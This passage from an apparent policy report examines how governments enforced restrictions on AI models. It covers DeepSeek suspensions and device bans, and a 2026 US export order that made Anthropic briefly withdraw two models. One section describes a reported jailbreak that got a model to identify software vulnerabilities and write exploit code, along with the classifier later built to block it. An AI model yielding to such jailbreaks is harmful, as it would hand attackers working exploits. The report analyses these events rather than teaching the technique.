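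In South Korea, DeepSeek accepted a recommendation from the privacy regulator, the PIPC, to suspend its app, but the suspension affected only people who did not yet have it. The PIPC said so when it announced the suspension, and advised people who kept using DeepSeek not to type in personal information.

The PIPC's findings, published on 24 April, were more specific than the Garante's. DeepSeek had passed Korean users' personal data to companies in China and the United States from its launch in January, without asking for consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. It had also sent what users typed into the chatbot, along with details of their devices and networks, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek told the PIPC that it used the company's services to improve security and user experience, but the PIPC considered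 it unnecessary to send users' text for that purpose.

DeepSeek had stopped sending the text on 10 April, before the findings came out. During the inquiry it also added an age check and let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the text already sent to Volcano Engine, establish a proper legal basis for transfers abroad and publish its privacy policy in Korean. On 28 April the app returned to the stores with a revised policy that included a section on Korean law and let users refuse some of the transfers. The app's return showed that DeepSeek had accepted the policy changes, but not whether Volcano Engine had deleted any of the text.

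The suspension's effect on the number of users is hard to isolate because the initial excitement about DeepSeek had faded before the suspension began. WiseApp, a Korean firm that tracks app use, estimated that 1.21 million people used DeepSeek in the fourth week of January, which put it second to ChatGPT among AI chatbots. Mobile Index, a rival tracker, estimated that the app had about 190,000 daily users on 28 January and about 75,000 a week later, while it was still freely available. Any later decline would have to be much steeper than that to be evidence that the suspension drove people away, and app figures would not include those who moved to the website.

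The Korean measure was an even milder withdrawal than the Italian one, but it put more effective pressure on DeepSeek. DeepSeek wanted new Korean users, the PIPC had told it what to fix, and the app came back once it had fixed enough. The Garante no longer had this leverage when it wrote its order, because DeepSeek had already chosen to leave the Italian app stores.

### Berlin's request to Apple and Google

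In May 2025 Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to make its transfers of German users' data to China comply with the GDPR, stop the transfers, or withdraw its app from the German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act.

A report of this kind obliges a platform to examine the complaint and reach a decision, but it does not order the platform to remove anything. Kamp's request therefore left Apple and Google to judge a question of data protection law on which no court had ruled. Google said it was reviewing the report, and neither company announced a removal in the weeks that followed. If they had agreed to the request, Germany would have been in roughly the same position as Italy, where the app was gone from the stores but the website was still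 accessible.

### Copies that DeepSeek does not run

Even if DeepSeek had obeyed the Garante in full and refused every connection from Italy, Italians could still have used R1, the model that made it famous. The company had published R1's weights on 20 January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and share them, including for profit. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service on 29 January, and Amazon did the same on 30 January, the day of the order. The full model has 671 billion weights, but DeepSeek also released much smaller models that it had trained to imitate R1, and some of these run on an ordinary laptop.

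The Garante's order applied only to the two DeepSeek companies and the processing they carried out "in the context of the DeepSeek service". When a firm in Milan runs R1 on its own machines, DeepSeek receives no data, so it has no processing to limit. The AGCM's commitments do not cover use outside DeepSeek's own service either. The Italian warning appears on DeepSeek's web pages, so a person who uses the model through another company's site will see a warning only if that company adds one.

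Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the order. The Garante objected to what DeepSeek did with people's data, including storing it in China. A copy of the model on a server in Italy avoids that problem, so an Italian who switched to one from DeepSeek's website would have done roughly what the Garante wanted. If the company running the copy mishandled data, the Garante could act against it under the GDPR.

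An authority that objected to the model itself, for instance because it gave dangerous help with cyber-attacks, would be in a far worse position, since each copy would pose the same danger as the original.

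## What could governments enforce on their own devices and on a company at home?

Governments could ban DeepSeek from official phones and computers without the company's help because they control the equipment. There is little independent evidence, though, of how fully their agencies complied. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 had a much wider effect. On the day it received the order, the company announced that it was shutting down two models for customers everywhere.

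### Bans in Australia, Taiwan and Texas

On 4 February 2025 Stephanie Foster, the secretary of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, issued a binding direction to federal agencies. They had to prevent access to DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on government systems and devices, and remove any they found, according to the department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. The direction covered public servants, politicians and their staff, but not government-owned corporations such as Australia Post. Agencies had to report their compliance to the department, according to an article on opposition senator Paterson's website.

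InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reported that agencies could seek an exemption from the ban only for national security or regulatory work, which includes law enforcement. Under Australia's 2023 TikTok ban, by contrast, an agency's chief security officer could approve an exemption for any "legitimate business reason". Australian states soon issued matching rules. The South Australian Government (2025) applied its ban from 5 February, and the WA Government's *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) gave agencies in Western Australia until 19 February to report that they had complied.

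Taiwan's ban covered more kinds of organisation but was vaguer about enforcement. On 31 January 2025 the government classified DeepSeek as a product that endangers national cybersecurity, which brought it under restrictions dating from 2019. These apply to central and local government, public schools, state-owned enterprises and public venues, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*. The ministries in charge of critical infrastructure must also make sure its operators comply.

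The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the ministry did not explain how it would enforce the ban. Lee Yen-hsiu, an opposition legislator, objected that such broad restrictions could harm research and teaching. Two days later the cabinet's spokeswoman said that public universities and research institutions could use DeepSeek with approval. The science minister advised them to download the model to computers that held no personal data.

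Texas also acted on 31 January, when Governor Greg Abbott added DeepSeek and five other Chinese-linked apps to the state's list of prohibited technologies, according to iHeart's *Abbott Issues Ban on Chinese AI, Social Media Apps For State-Issued Devices* (2025). State employees and contractors may not download or use the apps on state devices or on personal devices used for work. An earlier law from the Texas Legislature (2023) required public bodies to remove certain social media apps from devices they owned or leased, but the DeepSeek ban rests on the governor's order.

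A ban on one named product doesn't cover new ones. In January 2026 Abbott added 26 names to the Texas list, including the AI developers Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (2026). He put the Texas Cyber Command, a state agency founded in 2025, in charge of proposing further additions. Australia's federal government had taken a similar approach in October 2025, when Foster issued a direction based on a standing "Deny List" of products, as Cyber Daily reported.

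### How well the bans work

Agencies can enforce these bans with ordinary device-management software, as Queensland's policy suggested (iTnews, *Most Australian states and territories ban DeepSeek*). An employee who gets around the block risks disciplinary action.

All 100 Australian federal bodies in the 2024–25 assessment reported full compliance with the DeepSeek direction, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) Assessment Report 2024–25* relies on annual self-assessments, not audits or records of network traffic. The department plans to test a way of verifying the self-assessments because of what it calls "optimism bias".

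The perfect score calls for some caution because IDM also reported that only 22 per cent of Australian government entities had reached the required level on all eight basic cybersecurity measures, one of which is control over which programs can run on a computer. Removing one app and blocking a website is a far smaller task, so the agencies may well have done it. But an agency with poor control over its computers may also miss a copy without noticing.

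Private phones are a larger gap. South Australia's ban does not cover personal devices, although agencies must assess the risk if they let staff use their own phones for work. Agencies must also tell staff not to put government information into DeepSeek. An employee can still type part of a document into DeepSeek on a private phone at home, and the agency has no practical way to find out.

Texas narrows this gap by covering personal devices used for work. Texas A&M System's *Prohibited Technology* (2026) applies the rules to employees, contractors, interns and anyone who uses its universities' networks, which presumably includes students on campus wi-fi. Students can get around a network block by switching their phones to mobile data.

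The bans in South Australia and Victoria contain an exclusion meant for copies of the model that DeepSeek does not run. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* does not cover an open-source language model if an agency runs it on a government system with suitable safeguards and its "entire codebase is available for inspection". South Australia uses the same definition. It is unclear whether R1, the DeepSeek model with published weights, qualifies, because the company did not release all the code and data it used for training. But the exclusion fits the concern behind these bans, that DeepSeek collects data the Chinese government could demand.

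### The US federal bans

US federal agencies at first made their own decisions about DeepSeek. Fortune (2025) reported that NASA and the Navy had blocked it by early February 2025. A bill to remove DeepSeek from all federal agencies went to a House committee on 7 February 2025 and had advanced no further by June 2026, according to Congress Docket's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025).

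Congress instead included a military ban in the annual defence act, which became law in December 2025. The provision (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*) gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal from the department's systems of any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. Contractors may not use such AI in their work for the department. The secretary can grant waivers for research, security testing, military operations and "mission critical functions", which could cover a great deal. The act only required the secretary to consider a ban on AI from other Chinese companies. Congress also barred intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press.

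Most civilian agencies came under a similar ban in 2026. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued an order in late July and made it public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The order requires agencies to remove DeepSeek's models and technology that others have developed using them, according to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), which cites the BBC.

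The order is much harder to carry out because it extends to other companies' technology. A supplier may have built a DeepSeek model into its own product under another name. An agency that blocks connections to DeepSeek will not detect this, because the agency's data goes to the supplier. The agency therefore has to rely on the supplier to disclose which model the product uses. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) described tracking such products as a major challenge.

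The published reasons do not fully explain the order's scope. The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), a Reuters story, cited concern about the transfer of sensitive data to China. That is a reason to ban DeepSeek's own service, but a copy on an American supplier's servers need not send anything to China. A ban on such copies makes more sense if DHS also distrusts the model's output, for instance because it might write insecure code.

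In February 2026 the US government imposed the same kind of ban on an American company. President Trump instructed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In March a federal judge in California suspended the instruction while Anthropic's lawsuit continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation that the department had made under a separate law. The instruction did not end federal use of Anthropic's models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the government cleared more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, and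 that Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts.

### How an order about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

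Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad, and this included its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and that day the company announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

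Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Geoblocking would not have been enough, because a Canadian living in Texas connects from an American IP address. The company could perhaps have built a passport check, but not before the order took effect.

The shutdown also covered access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It applied in every country, so users could not bypass it with a VPN.

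Anthropic obeyed the order even though it called it a misunderstanding. A wilful breach of US export-control law carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and Anthropic's managers, unlike DeepSeek's, live where the government can prosecute them. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove noted that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale. A request had apparently not been enough. Bove cited a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted calls to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

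The models had been on the market for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on them. Customers could return to Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, or use a competitor's, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But at least one customer, Legion LegalTech, which had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Substitutes were less obvious for the Glasswing partners, because Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding software flaws. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also took a valuable tool away from American cyber-defenders for two weeks.

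### Whether the models were dangerous

The government feared a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reported a method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. If foreign attackers could use such methods to reach the full abilities of Mythos 5, Fable 5's safeguards would no longer protect anyone.

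Anthropic replied that the method gave an attacker nothing new. It said the government had at first offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

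These tests are fairly strong evidence that the reported jailbreak did little harm, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. They do not show that a different jailbreak would be equally harmless. Anthropic thought someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But it expected the same of every developer's safeguards, and it argued that if every developer had to withdraw models over narrow jailbreaks, almost all new releases would stop.

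Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, defended the decision at a congressional hearing in July. He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for such evaluations. By Anthropic's account, researchers at that centre later tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency shutdown.

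### How the models came back

The government relaxed the order first for Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Access to Mythos 5 was easier to control because Anthropic already knew who its users were. Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for, stayed offline.

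The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after being unavailable for almost three weeks. Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the government before offering Mythos 5 to more partners, so the government kept some influence over access after the formal order ended.

Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes the product slightly less convenient for customers.

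Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test them before release
- to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

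Anthropic presented these partly as a continuation of earlier cooperation, and it is unclear how many the government demanded in return for lifting the order. In an executive order of 2 June, the president had already asked developers to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" if they did not volunteer. On 26 June another company, evidently OpenAI, released new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown.

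### The legal doubts

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department often sends these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

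Mayer Brown, a law firm, questioned whether the law allows this. The department can control "technology", which the law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, but the letter did not identify that item. The letter also treated access to a model over the internet as an export. But in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer did not receive the underlying technology or source code.

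Mayer Brown also pointed to a bill before Congress that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the three opinions, since legislators sometimes write a law only to remove doubt. The letter also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using the rule against people from every country.

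The order also went through less review than an ordinary licence application, which the State, Defense and Energy departments examine. Those departments do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the rules did not require one. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

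Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that the department had exceeded its powers, but the order's withdrawal may have left the court with nothing to decide. Even a company with a good legal case would have to keep its model offline until a court ruled, or risk prosecution.
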